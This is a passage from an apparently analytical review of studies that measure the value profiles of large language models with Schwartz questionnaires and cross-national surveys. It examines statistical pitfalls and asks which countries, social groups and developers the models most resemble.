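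Runs that scored higher on benevolence tended to score lower on conformity. When Hadar-Shoval and colleagues pooled all 40 runs from August, the two values had a correlation of −0.55, and the November runs gave −0.54. The researchers present the August correlations as similar to Schwartz's model, but benevolence and conformity are neighbours on his circle and should tend to rise together. Self-direction and stimulation, also neighbours, had a correlation of −0.47. The negative correlations probably reflect contrasts between the four models, since a correlation across 40 runs of only four models depends heavily on how those four happen to differ.

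To test whether the models had distinct profiles, the researchers used linear discriminant analysis, which finds weighted combinations of scores that separate different models while keeping runs of the same model close together. The first combination of the ten values accounted for 78% of the separation between models, and the second for another 21%. The separation was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < .001). The models therefore differed from one another more than each varied between runs.

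However, the weights were fitted to the same 40 runs that they were then used to separate. With ten scores to combine, this makes the separation look cleaner than it would be on new runs. A stricter test would fit the weights on some runs and use them to identify the model behind others. Even a perfect score would show only that the profiles can be told apart, which could be true if the models shared the same top three values and differed slightly in the middle of the ranking.

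### Runs are not respondents

The tests against the human median have a more serious problem. A one-sample t-test divides the gap between a model's average $m$ and the human median $h$ by the uncertainty of the model's average:

$$t = \frac{m - h}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of runs and $s$ is the standard deviation between them. In a survey of people, a larger $n$ samples more of the population and $s$ reflects how much individuals differ, whereas in ten runs of one model $s$ reflects only how much randomness the settings allow. If a model gives almost the same answers every time, $s$ is tiny and almost any gap becomes statistically significant.

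Suppose a model's scores on a value vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. After correcting for the number of tests, Hadar-Shoval and colleagues required a $t$ of at least 2.53. A gap of 0.08 points reaches that threshold with 10 runs, but 0.06 is enough with 20 runs of the same model. The researchers' colour map shows $t$ values, so a deep colour can mean a large gap, a very consistent model, or both.

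The test also ignores uncertainty in the human figure, which it treats as exact. That figure is the median of 49 group averages, so Romania's 226 respondents count as much as the 6,867 from the United States. The groups vary widely around the median; for tradition, the middle half score between −0.94 and −0.33. A model that consistently scored −0.50 would differ significantly from the median of −0.72 and still be well within the ordinary range of human societies.

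Schwartz and Cieciuch warn against treating the figures as norms. Most of their samples consist of people who were easy to recruit, many of them students, and 59% of the respondents are women. The PVQ-RR also failed their test of scalar invariance, which the PVQ-21 meets only in part. They published the percentiles to give a sense of the values' relative importance. The data are therefore better used to see how far outside the range of human groups a model falls, and on which values.

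### The order under a plain prompt

*Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* examines how closely the models' ranking matches the one most people share. Its basic prompt, which is close to what a person would see, asks how much each described person "is like you" and tells the model not to explain its answers. Four other prompts assign the model a name, a description or a favoured value. Each model received every prompt 300 times, half with the male version of the PVQ-RR and half with the female one, at temperatures of 0 and 0.7.

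For many combinations of model and prompt, the rank correlation with the human order was above 0.8. One clear exception was GPT-4 under the basic prompt, where the correlation was very low. This is striking because GPT-4 was one of the strongest models in the study and the basic prompt comes closest to asking about the model itself. GPT-4 matched the human order when it answered under a name.

The published tables give value scores only for the prompts that assign a name or a favoured value, so they do not show which values GPT-4 ranked differently from most people. The paper's discussion notes that, under the basic prompt, models tended either to vary very little between runs or to respond differently to items that measure the same value. If a model rates most portraits alike, or rates them inconsistently, its ranking depends on tiny differences. Its low correlation could then come from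 weak preferences rather than from preferences unlike people's.

The researchers conclude that models cannot be treated as individuals with a coherent set of priorities. The rankings alone don't support a claim that strong, which also relies on how the answers correlate with one another from run to run. The order in which models rank values often matches the order most people share, but GPT-4 shows that it doesn't always.

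### Order, distance and spread

Three measures help to separate the ways in which a model can resemble people. Let $m_v$ and $h_v$ be the model's and people's centred scores on value $v$, let $d_v$ be the difference between the two ranks of that value, and let $n$ be the number of values. The rank correlation compares only the order:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_v d_v^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The root-mean-square distance is a typical gap between the two scores for the same value, in points on the response scale:

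$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_v (m_v-h_v)^2}$$

The ratio of spreads is the standard deviation of the model's scores across the values, divided by that of the human scores. A ratio of 2 means the model's scores are twice as spread out as the human scores.

The next table shows these measures for Gemini Pro, which answered under assigned names at temperature zero. Ranks are in brackets. The last column shows Gemini's scores divided by the ratio of spreads, 2.38, which gives them the same spread as people's scores without changing their order.

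| Value | Middle half of the 49 groups | Human median | Gemini Pro | Gemini Pro, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence: caring | 0.56 to 0.89 | 0.79 (1) | 1.56 (3) | 0.66 |
| Benevolence: dependability | 0.55 to 0.91 | 0.73 (2) | 1.48 (5) | 0.62 |
| Self-direction: action | 0.47 to 0.73 | 0.60 (3) | 1.20 (7) | 0.50 |
| Self-direction: thought | 0.39 to 0.70 | 0.58 (4) | 1.48 (4) | 0.62 |
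| Universalism: concern | 0.38 to 0.67 | 0.50 (5) | 1.68 (1) | 0.71 |
| Universalism: tolerance | 0.18 to 0.51 | 0.37 (6) | 1.63 (2) | 0.69 |
| Security: societal | 0.13 to 0.44 | 0.32 (7) | 0.60 (8) | 0.25 |
| Security: personal | 0.22 to 0.37 | 0.28 (8) | −0.75 (14) | −0.32 |
| Hedonism | 0.09 to 0.48 | 0.23 (9) | 0.04 (10) | 0.02 |
| Achievement | −0.05 to 0.28 | 0.08 (10) | −0.35 (11) | −0.15 |
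| Face | −0.11 to 0.20 | 0.05 (11) | −0.68 (13) | −0.29 |
| Universalism: nature | −0.24 to 0.09 | −0.11 (12) | 1.29 (6) | 0.54 |
| Stimulation | −0.29 to 0.01 | −0.11 (13) | −0.68 (12) | −0.29 |
| Conformity: interpersonal | −0.34 to 0.04 | −0.16 (14) | −0.90 (16) | −0.38 |
| Humility | −0.33 to −0.10 | −0.21 (15) | 0.52 (9) | 0.22 |
| Conformity: rules | −0.46 to −0.12 | −0.26 (16) | −1.18 (17) | −0.50 |
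| Tradition | −0.94 to −0.33 | −0.72 (17) | −0.88 (15) | −0.37 |
| Power: resources | −1.59 to −0.99 | −1.33 (18) | −3.09 (19) | −1.30 |
| Power: dominance | −1.56 to −1.11 | −1.40 (19) | −2.98 (18) | −1.25 |

The squared differences in rank add up to 188, so the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 188)/(19 × 360), or 0.84. Personal security, care for nature and humility are each six places away from their human rank and account for more than half of the total. The other 16 values are at most four places off.

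The distance is large despite this agreement. The squared differences in score add up to 16.98 across the 19 values, so a typical gap is √(16.98/19) = 0.95, nearly a full point on a six-point scale. Gemini's scores have a standard deviation of 1.43, compared with 0.60 for people, which gives the ratio of 2.4. Its scores span 4.8 of the scale's 5 possible points, while the human medians span 2.2. Gemini falls outside the middle half of human groups on 18 of the 19 values, while a typical group would fall outside on about half of them.

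The three results fit together through a simple identity. When both profiles average zero,

$$D^2 = (s_m - s_h)^2 + 2s_m s_h(1-r)$$

where $s_m$ and $s_h$ are the two standard deviations and $r$ is the ordinary correlation between the scores, here 0.88. The first term measures the difference in spread and the second the difference in pattern. For Gemini they come to 0.69 and 0.20, so about three quarters of the squared distance comes from spread. A model that doubled every human score would have a perfect rank correlation and still be 0.60 points away.

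Rescaling the scores reduces the distance from 0.95 to 0.29 and changes which values look unusual. Gemini's power scores move from more than 1.5 points below people's to slightly above them. Its original power scores are therefore no lower than one would expect from a model that exaggerates all its preferences. Its scores for humility and care for nature are still well above people's, and its score for personal security is well below. These differences are more likely to reflect something distinctive about Gemini than its low power score is.

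A wide spread of scores may reflect a habit of answering, which centring does not correct. The rescaled column helps identify differences in pattern, but it can't show whether Gemini has stronger preferences or just uses the ends of the scale more freely.

Other profiles from the same source give different combinations of the three measures. All of them come from models answering under names.

| Model | Temperature | Rank correlation | Distance | Ratio of spreads |
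|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 0 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 2.4 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4 | 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 1.7 |

GPT-4's extra spread comes entirely from the two power values. Without them, its scores are about as spread out as people's, whereas Gemini's ratio at temperature zero rises to 2.6. GPT-4 is outside the middle half of human groups on nine values, as an ordinary group might be, but its power scores are more than a point below the median. Its six highest values tie at +0.65, probably because it gave nearly all of their portraits the top rating. With no higher rating available to separate them, GPT-4 could show its preferences only at the bottom of the scale.

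In the second row, raising the temperature brings Gemini Pro closer to people in distance but makes its order of values much less like theirs. Caring for close others falls from third place to 13th. GPT-4 and the two Gemma models barely change between the two temperatures, so the shift may come from a fault in this one set of data. Even if it does, it shows that distance and rank correlation can disagree about which profile is more human, so one measure is not enough.

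Models can also show wide spreads when they aren't playing a named person. When Hyland and colleagues presented all the items to GPT-4o-mini in one prompt, its scores for the ten basic values had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the human medians and a spread 1.9 times as wide.

These ratios compare a model with an average of many people, and a society's average profile is usually flatter than its members' individual profiles. If half a population scored +1 on tradition and the other half −2, the average would be −0.5, which is milder than anyone's actual score. Gemini's figures are averages too, but its runs differ only in a name and the gender of the portraits, so they probably vary less than people do. A ratio of 2.4 therefore shows that Gemini's profile is more extreme than a typical society's, but comparing it with a typical person's would require individual respondents' answers.

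*Lessons Without Borders?* (Wu and Piper, 2026) compares models with individual people, using stories instead of a questionnaire. The researchers took Wikipedia plot summaries of 14 novels, one for each of 14 language-country pairs, and machine-translated them so that each was available in all 14 languages. For each story in each language, three people described the moral in a sentence or so, giving 588 human answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and five smaller models did the same task, writing as native speakers from the relevant country. The researchers then sorted the morals by the Schwartz values they expressed.

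Human raters preferred the leading models' morals, which were also close in meaning to the human ones. But the models' morals varied much less across languages and concentrated on a narrower set of widely shared values. Before the comparison, Wu and Piper had replaced about 12% of the human morals for resembling machine-written text too closely. Replacing them could have exaggerated the contrast, but the results held when Wu and Piper repeated the analysis with those morals included.

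## Which countries and social groups do the models most resemble?

A human average over dozens of countries cannot show which people the models most resemble. Researchers have reached three different conclusions: the models are closest to educated people in north-western Europe, to Westerners in general, or to nobody, because their responses fall outside the range of every population surveyed.

The evidence on broad social attitudes best supports the first answer, although the models are often more extreme than the people they most resemble. There is less evidence on Schwartz's values, because none of the large comparisons ranks countries by how closely their value profiles match a model's.

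### Ten models and 50,116 respondents

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compares ten commercial models with all 50,116 respondents to the 11th round of the European Social Survey, which covered 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. The comparison uses 47 questions about values and opinions, including the 21 in the PVQ-21 and 26 on subjects such as trust, income differences, climate change, gay rights and gender equality.

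The ten models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, and two of them are the same Mistral model at different levels of reasoning effort. Each model answered every question 20 times in English, and its most frequent answer counted as its position. Three of the climate questions appear in three wordings each, bringing the survey to 53 items. For their main results, Wightman and colleagues dropped eight items that at least one model had refused to answer on every attempt, including one on where the respondent stands between left and right.

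They then scored how close each person's answer was to each model's. If a person answers $x$ and a model answers $y$ to a question with $R$ answer options, the alignment score is

$$A = 1 - \frac{|x - y|}{R}$$

Suppose a model and a survey respondent each rate how much they resemble someone who wants everyone to have equal opportunities. If the model answers 1 ("very much like me" in the survey's raw coding) and the respondent answers 3, the score is 1 − 2/6, or 0.67. This divides by the number of options, 6, but the appendix describes $R$ as the range of the scale, which is 5. Dividing by 5 would give 0.60.

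A respondent's alignment with a model is the average of these scores over all questions. Some models score higher than others with nearly all respondents, so the researchers measured how far each group's average alignment with a model was above or below the whole sample's. They then averaged these differences over the ten models.

### Country, class and religion

Swedes' answers were the closest to the models' and Bulgarians' were the furthest away. Scandinavian and central European countries generally resembled the models more closely, while some Balkan and Baltic countries resembled them least. The table gives the main published gaps, and its last column multiplies each one by six to show how much further apart the answers would be on a six-point item.

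| Comparison | Closer to the models | Further from the models | Gap in alignment | Points on a six-point item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Sweden | Bulgaria | 0.0896 | 0.54 |
| Religious denomination | Protestants | Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians | 0.051 | 0.31 |
| Feeling about household income | Most comfortable | Least comfortable | 0.0385 | 0.23 |
| Sex | Women | Men | 0.0095 | 0.06 |

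A difference of about half a point per question is modest, but it is larger than the gap between any two groups defined by a single social characteristic.

Alignment rises with education and income, with a further jump between master's degrees and doctorates. It is also higher among white-collar workers and people whose families had few money troubles during their childhood. Unemployed people tend to score low. Non-religious respondents match the models better than religious ones, and Muslims have the lowest average alignment of any social group, 0.035 below the average for the whole sample.

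Some results don't fit the idea that the models resemble urban graduates. People who live on farms or in the countryside match the models better than people in big cities do. The people who spend the least time online and those who spend the most are both among the best matched. On average, the youngest and oldest respondents match worst, but the models differ so much on age that this average is a poor guide to any one of them.

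Wightman and colleagues tested whether countries such as Sweden resemble the models more than countries such as Bulgaria simply because their populations are richer or less religious. They made the social make-up of all 30 countries similar by giving more weight to respondents whose characteristics were common in the whole sample but rare in their own country. The spread between countries barely changed. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294, and no model's fell by more than 0.0025. However, the reweighting didn't fully balance religious denomination, so religion may still explain part of the difference between the Protestant north and the Orthodox south-east.

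Country alone explained between 7.3% (Mistral Large) and 27.8% (Opus 4.6) of the variation in how closely respondents matched a model. For every model, country explained about as much as, or more than, all 15 social characteristics together. Country and social background combined explained between 27.8% and 42.8%, leaving more than half of the variation unexplained for every model. People from the same country and similar backgrounds therefore still differ a good deal in how closely they match.

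### The PVQ questions alone

The gaps between countries and groups come from the whole set of questions, most of which are not about Schwartz's values. Wightman and colleagues also analysed the 21 PVQ portraits separately, again predicting individual alignment. In that analysis, country explained much less of the variation for the GPT and DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium, both in absolute terms and relative to social background. Country was clearly a better predictor than social background only for Opus 4.6.

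The contrast between Sweden and Bulgaria therefore probably comes largely from the other questions. Wightman and colleagues suggest that answers on practical issues partly reflect a country's political climate and media. Two people who both say equal treatment matters to them can still disagree about whether same-sex couples should be allowed to adopt. On such questions, most of the models either refuse to answer or support equal rights, which puts them at odds with conservative respondents. The researchers think this may explain the religious differences and perhaps the small difference between men and women.

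The smaller role of country on the PVQ also fits research on people. Wightman and colleagues cite Fischer and Schwartz, who argued in 2011 that values vary much more within countries than between them.

Sweden's first place means that chat-tuned models' opinions on a mix of values, social issues and politics are closer to Swedes' than to other Europeans'. Wightman and colleagues give no ranking of countries for the portraits alone, so the result does not show that the models have a Swedish value profile.

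### Scale habits, the midpoint and English

Wightman and colleagues compared raw answers without centring them, so their alignment scores mix what people value with how they use a rating scale. Suppose a model rates an equality portrait 6 and a wealth portrait 2, with 6 meaning "very much like me". One person rates the two portraits 5 and 1, and another rates them 5 and 3. Both people are one point from the model on each portrait, so each has an alignment score of 0.83. After centring, the first person's profile would be identical to the model's, while the second person's would be half as pronounced.

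A model that usually gives middle answers can also score well without resembling anyone in particular. If people's answers to a six-point question were spread evenly over the options, a model that always answered 3 would score 0.75 on average, and one that always answered 1 would score 0.58. Real answers are less evenly spread, but middle answers still tend to score fairly well where people disagree widely.

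This makes the models' overall scores hard to interpret, and a high score is not good evidence that a model shares Europeans' values. The scores range from 0.58 for GPT-5.5 and Mistral Medium to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7. Mistral Large tends to answer at the midpoint, as does either Opus 4.7 (according to the main text) or Opus 4.6 (according to the appendix).

The midpoint could also distort the group comparisons, because a model that stays near the middle of the scale will match people who avoid the ends. Wightman and colleagues tested this by calculating how well an imaginary model that always chose the exact centre would match each group. Its score varied between groups, but not in a way that could explain the real models' pattern. Moderate answering may still contribute to the results for some groups and models. It probably does for Opus 4.6, whose alignment falls clearly as respondents'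 answers become more extreme. Country also matters more for Opus 4.6 than for any other model on the PVQ, and part of that effect could come from national differences in how strongly people express themselves.

Respondents took the survey in their own countries' languages, while the models answered only in English. Wightman and colleagues cite evidence that the survey measures much the same concepts across Europe, but that evidence is about people and doesn't show that a model would give the same answers in Bulgarian as in English. The study also used only one wording of each prompt.

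The group differences are at least robust to randomness in the models' replies. They stayed stable when the researchers resampled each model's 20 answers, although the overall scores changed noticeably.

### People who share the models' top values

Research on people indicates only indirectly which groups share a profile led by universalism and self-direction, because there is no PVQ comparison for each group. Schwartz links both values to education. Self-direction rises steadily with years of schooling, while conformity, tradition and security fall. Universalism starts to rise only near the end of secondary school and is much higher among people who have attended university. University may broaden people's outlook, but people who already value universalism may also be more likely to attend.

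Older people and women tend to rate universalism higher than younger people and men do, but self-direction slightly lower. Because these differences run in opposite directions, education should be a better guide than age or sex to whether someone shares the models' top values. The European results fit this expectation. Resemblance to the models rises clearly with education, barely differs between the sexes, and varies with age in a way that depends on the model. These results are only indirect support, because they include all the questions, not just those about these two values.

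People who rate universalism highly tend to favour equality and the acceptance of immigrants, while people who rate security, conformity and tradition highly tend to favour law and order and traditional morality. A profile with high universalism and low tradition and conformity is therefore most typical of people with socially liberal, egalitarian views. Across 15 countries, basic values account for more of the variation in these political attitudes than age, sex, education and income do.

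Western European countries are the most likely match for the models. Schwartz's separate work on national cultures places those countries highest on equality and intellectual independence. The United States is a less likely match, since the American students in Schwartz and Bardi's data rated universalism well below the student average across nations. The African samples that put conformity first are much further from the models' profile.

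### Western answers on the World Values Survey

Comparisons beyond Europe mostly use the World Values Survey, which covers religion, politics and morality in dozens of countries. It does not measure Schwartz's ten values directly, but it can help test whether the models' values are broadly Western.

In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) selected ten American and ten Chinese models. They compared the models with 2,357 Americans and 2,808 Chinese people on 19 of the survey's questions, which ask how far acts such as divorce and euthanasia can be justified. They first standardised each respondent's ratings, which removes differences in overall level and spread that the European study leaves in. This comparison excludes five models that refused some of the questions.

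The remaining models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, wherever their developers were based. The Chinese models leaned this way less, but the difference was only about a tenth of the size of the lean. A second questionnaire, about moral intuitions, gave the same overall result. Because Haslett and colleagues compared only two countries, they could not tell whether the pattern was specifically American or more broadly Western.

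A comparison with 90 countries suggests that the pattern is not specifically American. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 a set of 55 questions, chosen largely because countries disagree about them. Claude's answers correlated most strongly with the national averages of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84). The United States came 14th at 0.77, and Libya came last at 0.28. The confidence intervals for Germany and the United States overlap, so the exact order is uncertain.

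Models' advice to users shows a similar lean. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) presented ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as if they came from users in ten countries. Two other models rated the advice on a scale from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers from the user's country. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.68 for Germany, so the advice was more individualist than the survey answers even in a well-matched western European country.

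Japan was the exception, with advice 0.43 points more collectivist than the survey answers. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to an outdated stereotype of Japan in the models' training text. The comparison is rough because it uses, for example, a country's views on divorce in place of its views on arranged marriage, and because the two rating models agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.58.

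"Western" is a loose label in this research. Psychologists often use the acronym WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) classifies countries by a combined score on all five parts, so a country's place in the high group depends on more than being Western. Income and education also correlate with alignment within Europe, which suggests that they matter apart from the difference between Western and other countries.

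### Are the models outside the human range?

*Do LLMs Have Values?* is the largest study to argue that the models resemble no population. It compares 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. The study gave each model 242 of the survey's questions and set each question in 625 situations that varied economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and the speaker's social rank.

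To express the answers as Schwartz values, they had five language models assign each question to one or more of the ten values and kept the majority's choice. They also rescaled every answer to between 0 and 1. A person's score on a value was the average of their answers to the questions assigned to it. They mapped the models' answers to values in a similar way.

Each country thus has a cloud of value profiles, one for each respondent, and each model has a cloud made up of its answers in different situations. The researchers measured the distance $W_2$ between two clouds with the formula

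$$W_2^2 = \sum_v (m_v - h_v)^2 + \operatorname{tr}(M) + \operatorname{tr}(H) - 2\operatorname{tr}\sqrt{\sqrt{M}\,H\,\sqrt{M}}$$

where $m_v$ and $h_v$ are the average scores of the model and the human group on value $v$, and the covariance matrices $M$ and $H$ describe how their scores vary around those averages. The first term is the squared gap between the averages, and the other terms together measure the difference in the size and shape of the clouds.

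Most of the models were further from their closest country than the two most distant countries were from each other (0.484). About 92% of the squared distance came from differences in the average profile. Of 21 representative models, 11 also had less variation than any national group.

This is good evidence that the models do not answer like a national population, but some individuals might still answer like them, since national averages are milder than many individuals' profiles. The paper gives the average distance between people as 0.527, on a simpler measure that uses only the gap between profiles. This is already more than 0.484, so an ordinary person could be further from a national average than any two national averages are from each other.

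On the simpler measure, the closed models listed in the paper are on average 0.98 from the global human mean, and the open models 0.75. Individual models vary widely. Claude Opus 4.6 is at 0.61 and ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 is at 0.54, both close to the human figure of 0.527, while Gemini 2.5 Pro is at 1.51, nearly three times that figure. Some models are therefore unusual even compared with individual people, but others are no further from the mean than many people are.

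A similar problem affects Pourdavood's comparison of Claude with 90 national averages. Claude fell outside the range of those averages on 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers. For example, it rated homosexuality 10 out of 10, or fully justifiable, while the highest national average was 9.02. Many people in that country must also have answered 10 for the average to be that high. A person who chose the end of the scale on so many subjects would be unusual, but national averages can't show how many people do this.

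### Why stimulation comes first

The value ranking in *Do LLMs Have Values?* looks quite different from the one from Schwartz's questionnaires. The paper lists the top three values for each of 22 models. The next table shows how often each value appears in those lists, alongside the PVQ-40 ranking that Chetvergov and colleagues found among open models.

| Value | Models with it in their top three, out of 22 | Rank on the PVQ-40 |
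|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | 15 | 6 |
| Self-direction | 12 | 1 |
| Achievement | 11 | 7 |
| Hedonism | 11 | 4 |
| Universalism | 8 | 2 |
| Benevolence | 6 | 3 |
| Conformity | 2 | 9 |
| Power | 1 | 10 |
| Security | 0 | 5 |
| Tradition | 0 | 8 |

Stimulation is the highest value for 11 of the 22 models, including nine of the 12 closed ones. GPT-4o-mini ranks stimulation first here, but between fifth and ninth across the five formats in which Hyland and colleagues gave it the PVQ-RR, so the choice of models does not fully explain the difference between the studies.

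A more likely cause is how the survey questions were matched to Schwartz's values. The questions were written for other purposes, and the five language models matched them to values afterwards. One question asks how important friends are in the respondent's life. All five models assigned it to stimulation and conformity, although Schwartz defines benevolence as concern for people one is close to. A model that rates friends as very important therefore scores higher on seeking excitement and obeying social norms. Agreement among the five models does little to rule out such mistakes, because they may all make the same one.

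The human results are a stronger reason for doubt. This mapping ranks universalism, power and conformity as the three highest values for people worldwide, but power came last in all the large human datasets collected with Schwartz's own questionnaires. Since the mapping moves power from last place to second, its power score must be measuring something else.

The scores are also averages of raw answers. If almost anyone would agree with the questions assigned to stimulation, stimulation will rank high regardless of how much the respondent cares about novelty. Schwartz's questionnaires can have this problem too, but he wrote their items to measure the ten values and tested them on people in many countries.

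The same weakness affects the paper's claim about which people the models most resemble. The researchers sorted the human respondents into five groups with similar profiles, and nine of the 12 closed models were closest to the smallest group, about 10.5% of respondents. People in this group score high on stimulation, power and self-direction and are most common in South America and Eastern Europe. That seems to contradict the European study, in which some Balkan countries matched the models worst. But the group is defined partly by the doubtful power score, so the models' closeness to it is weak evidence against a resemblance to north-western Europe.

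The distances between models and countries are less vulnerable to problems with how questions were assigned to Schwartz's values. The researchers used the same assignment for people and models, so a large distance still means that a model and a country's respondents answered the survey differently. But the assignment makes it hard to say which values account for the difference.

### Closest to north-western Europe, but more extreme

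A model can resemble one population more than any other and still be far from it. Claude Sonnet 4 is the clearest example. Its answers correlate best with Germany's, but on most of the questions tested they lie beyond every national average. A model would produce both results if it took the typical north-western European position on each question and moved it towards the end of the scale. Similarly, the order of Gemini Pro's PVQ-RR scores is close to the human one, but their spread is much wider.

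The models resemble Western countries more than China, but "generically Western" is too broad a description because Western countries differ in how well they match. The United States matches less well than several north-western European countries in the one comparison that ranks them all. Within Europe, poorer, less educated and more religious people match less well than others.

For Schwartz's ten values, the evidence that models resemble more educated people is firmer than the evidence that they resemble people from particular countries. More educated people tend to score high on self-direction and universalism, while country matters much less on the PVQ for most of the model families in the European study. A direct test would centre each person's and each model's PVQ-21 answers and compare the profiles by country and level of education. The survey data and Wightman and colleagues' code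 are public, so researchers could run this test without new interviews.

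## How much do developers and model generations differ?

Models from all the major developers share the same basic profile, with concern for others near the top and power near the bottom. They differ more on rules and self-direction, and some developers' models answer much less like people than others do. Whether a developer is Chinese or American predicts little of this variation.

The evidence on model generations is weaker. Value profiles change between one developer's successive releases, but in no consistent direction, and the published scores come from tests too different to show a trend.

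### Where popular models part ways

In a 2025 *Harvard Business Review* article, Loewen-Colón, Heblich and Birkenbach used the PVQ-RR to compare popular chat-tuned models. The models generally favoured universalism and concern for others, but differed notably in benevolence, self-direction and adherence to rules.

In Smith School of Business' interview *The Culture Clash with AI Bots*, Loewen-Colón says the team tested nine models as they were in February 2025. Claude, Mistral and DeepSeek put particular emphasis on following rules, while Grok and Llama scored much higher on self-direction. Loewen-Colón suggests that culture may play a part, since Mistral is French and DeepSeek is Chinese, but Claude, which also emphasises rules, is American.

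How a model ranks self-direction and conformity can also depend heavily on the prompt format. Across the five formats Hyland and colleagues tested, GPT-4o-mini ranked self-direction anywhere from third to seventh and conformity from fourth to seventh. Two models could therefore differ by several places on self-direction just because they respond differently to one format. A difference in benevolence would be more convincing, because GPT-4o-mini ranked it first or second in every format.

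Loewen-Colón suggests Grok or Llama for brainstorming and Claude, Mistral or DeepSeek for fields such as medicine, where rules matter. This assumes that a model's questionnaire answers predict how it will perform on these tasks. Loewen-Colón is also cautious about the results, because the same prompt can produce different answers and developers replace models faster than researchers can study them.

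### Is DeepSeek's profile collectivist?

*Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (Segerer, 2025) tested whether a model's values follow the culture behind its training text. Segerer gave the PVQ-40 to Gemini 2.0, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, describing DeepSeek as trained mainly on Chinese-language data. Segerer expected that if DeepSeek had absorbed a collectivist culture, it would rate self-transcendence higher and self-enhancement (power and achievement) lower than the two Western models. DeepSeek rated self-enhancement lower, but its self-transcendence ratings were not reliably different.

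Segerer analysed the ratings with an ordinal regression, which estimates how the odds of a higher rating depend on the model and the kind of value. Each figure in the table is the sum of the published estimates for one model and one kind of value. The figures are on a logarithmic scale, so an increase of 1 multiplies the odds of a higher rating by about 2.7. Gemini's ratings of openness to change are set to zero.

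| Higher-order value | Gemini 2.0 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | +1.27 | +1.74 | +1.24 |
| Openness to change | 0.00 | +0.48 | −0.38 |
| Conservation | 0.00 | +0.48 | −0.38 |
| Self-enhancement | −0.49 | −0.01 | −2.94 |

DeepSeek's self-enhancement figure is the sum of its lower ratings overall (−0.376), the lower ratings all three models give self-enhancement (−0.487), and an extra effect specific to DeepSeek (−2.08). Only the extra effect could be evidence of collectivism, because the Western models also rate self-enhancement lowest.

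Other Western models show the same tendency. Power ranked last among the values of the open models that Chetvergov and colleagues tested, and achievement ranked below the middle. According to *GYROval*, the full panel came from the Gemma, Granite, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and SOLAR families, whose developers are American, French, Chinese and South Korean. Power also ranked at or near the bottom of the PVQ-RR for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Pro, so low power scores are not limited to Chinese models.

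The extra effect for DeepSeek is also very imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from −5.28 to −0.096, so the odds of a higher rating could be from 9% to more than 99% lower than the other effects predict. The PVQ-40 has only seven self-enhancement portraits, three for power and four for achievement, so a few ratings of "not like me at all" could produce much of the result.

The regression also cannot show whether the two Western models, GPT-4o and Gemini, differ from each other as much as DeepSeek differs from them. It includes separate effects for DeepSeek's ratings of self-transcendence and self-enhancement but none for GPT-4o's, so it assumes that GPT-4o and Gemini have the same profile apart from GPT-4o's higher ratings overall. This is why the first two columns of the table differ by 0.48 in every row.

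DeepSeek's explanations of its ratings suggest another reason for the low scores. When asked about a person who wants to impress others, it replied that as an AI it had no personal goals or ambitions. Gemini also said it had no personal wish to impress people, but it chose a different rating, "a little like me", on the grounds that its developers and users judge its performance. Segerer acknowledges that DeepSeek's low scores may come from a design choice about how an AI should present itself.

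The raw averages fit either explanation. DeepSeek's ratings were furthest below the other models' on self-enhancement and openness to change, while the three models' ratings of conservation were more alike. DeepSeek may therefore rate conservation higher relative to its own average than the others do, which would fit a collectivist reading. But the portraits for openness, which in Segerer's grouping include hedonism, describe people who want excitement, pleasure and freedom. A model that denies having personal wants would also rate those portraits low.

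Evidence from other Chinese models counts against the cultural explanation for DeepSeek's low self-enhancement. In Haslett and colleagues' comparison, the Chinese models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Segerer included only one Chinese model, DeepSeek R1, and no human respondents, so the low score could be peculiar to that model.

### Differences between developers and distance from people

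The developer matters more than these small comparisons might suggest. *Do LLMs Have Values?* reports how far the average profile of each of 22 models is from the worldwide human average. The study's matching of survey questions to Schwartz's values is doubtful, but this affects the distances less than it affects the value rankings. For comparison, the average distance between people is 0.527.

| Developer | Models listed | Distance from the human average |
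|---|---|---|
| Tencent (Hunyuan) | 2 | 0.41 to 0.51 |
| ByteDance (Doubao) | 1 | 0.54 |
| Anthropic (Claude) | 2 | 0.61 to 0.64 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 5 | 0.70 to 0.91 |
| Meta (Llama) | 2 | 0.68 to 0.89 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.92 |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | 1 | 0.95 |
| OpenAI (GPT) | 6 | 0.95 to 1.14 |
| Zhipu AI (GLM) | 1 | 1.15 |
| Google (Gemini) | 1 | 1.51 |

Models from the same developer tend to have similar distances. Five developers have more than one model in the table, and among their 17 models, the developer accounts for about 89% of the variance in distance. Grouping the same models at random would give about 25% on average. The developer's country is much less informative, since distances range from 0.41 to 1.15 for Chinese models and from 0.61 to 1.51 for American ones.

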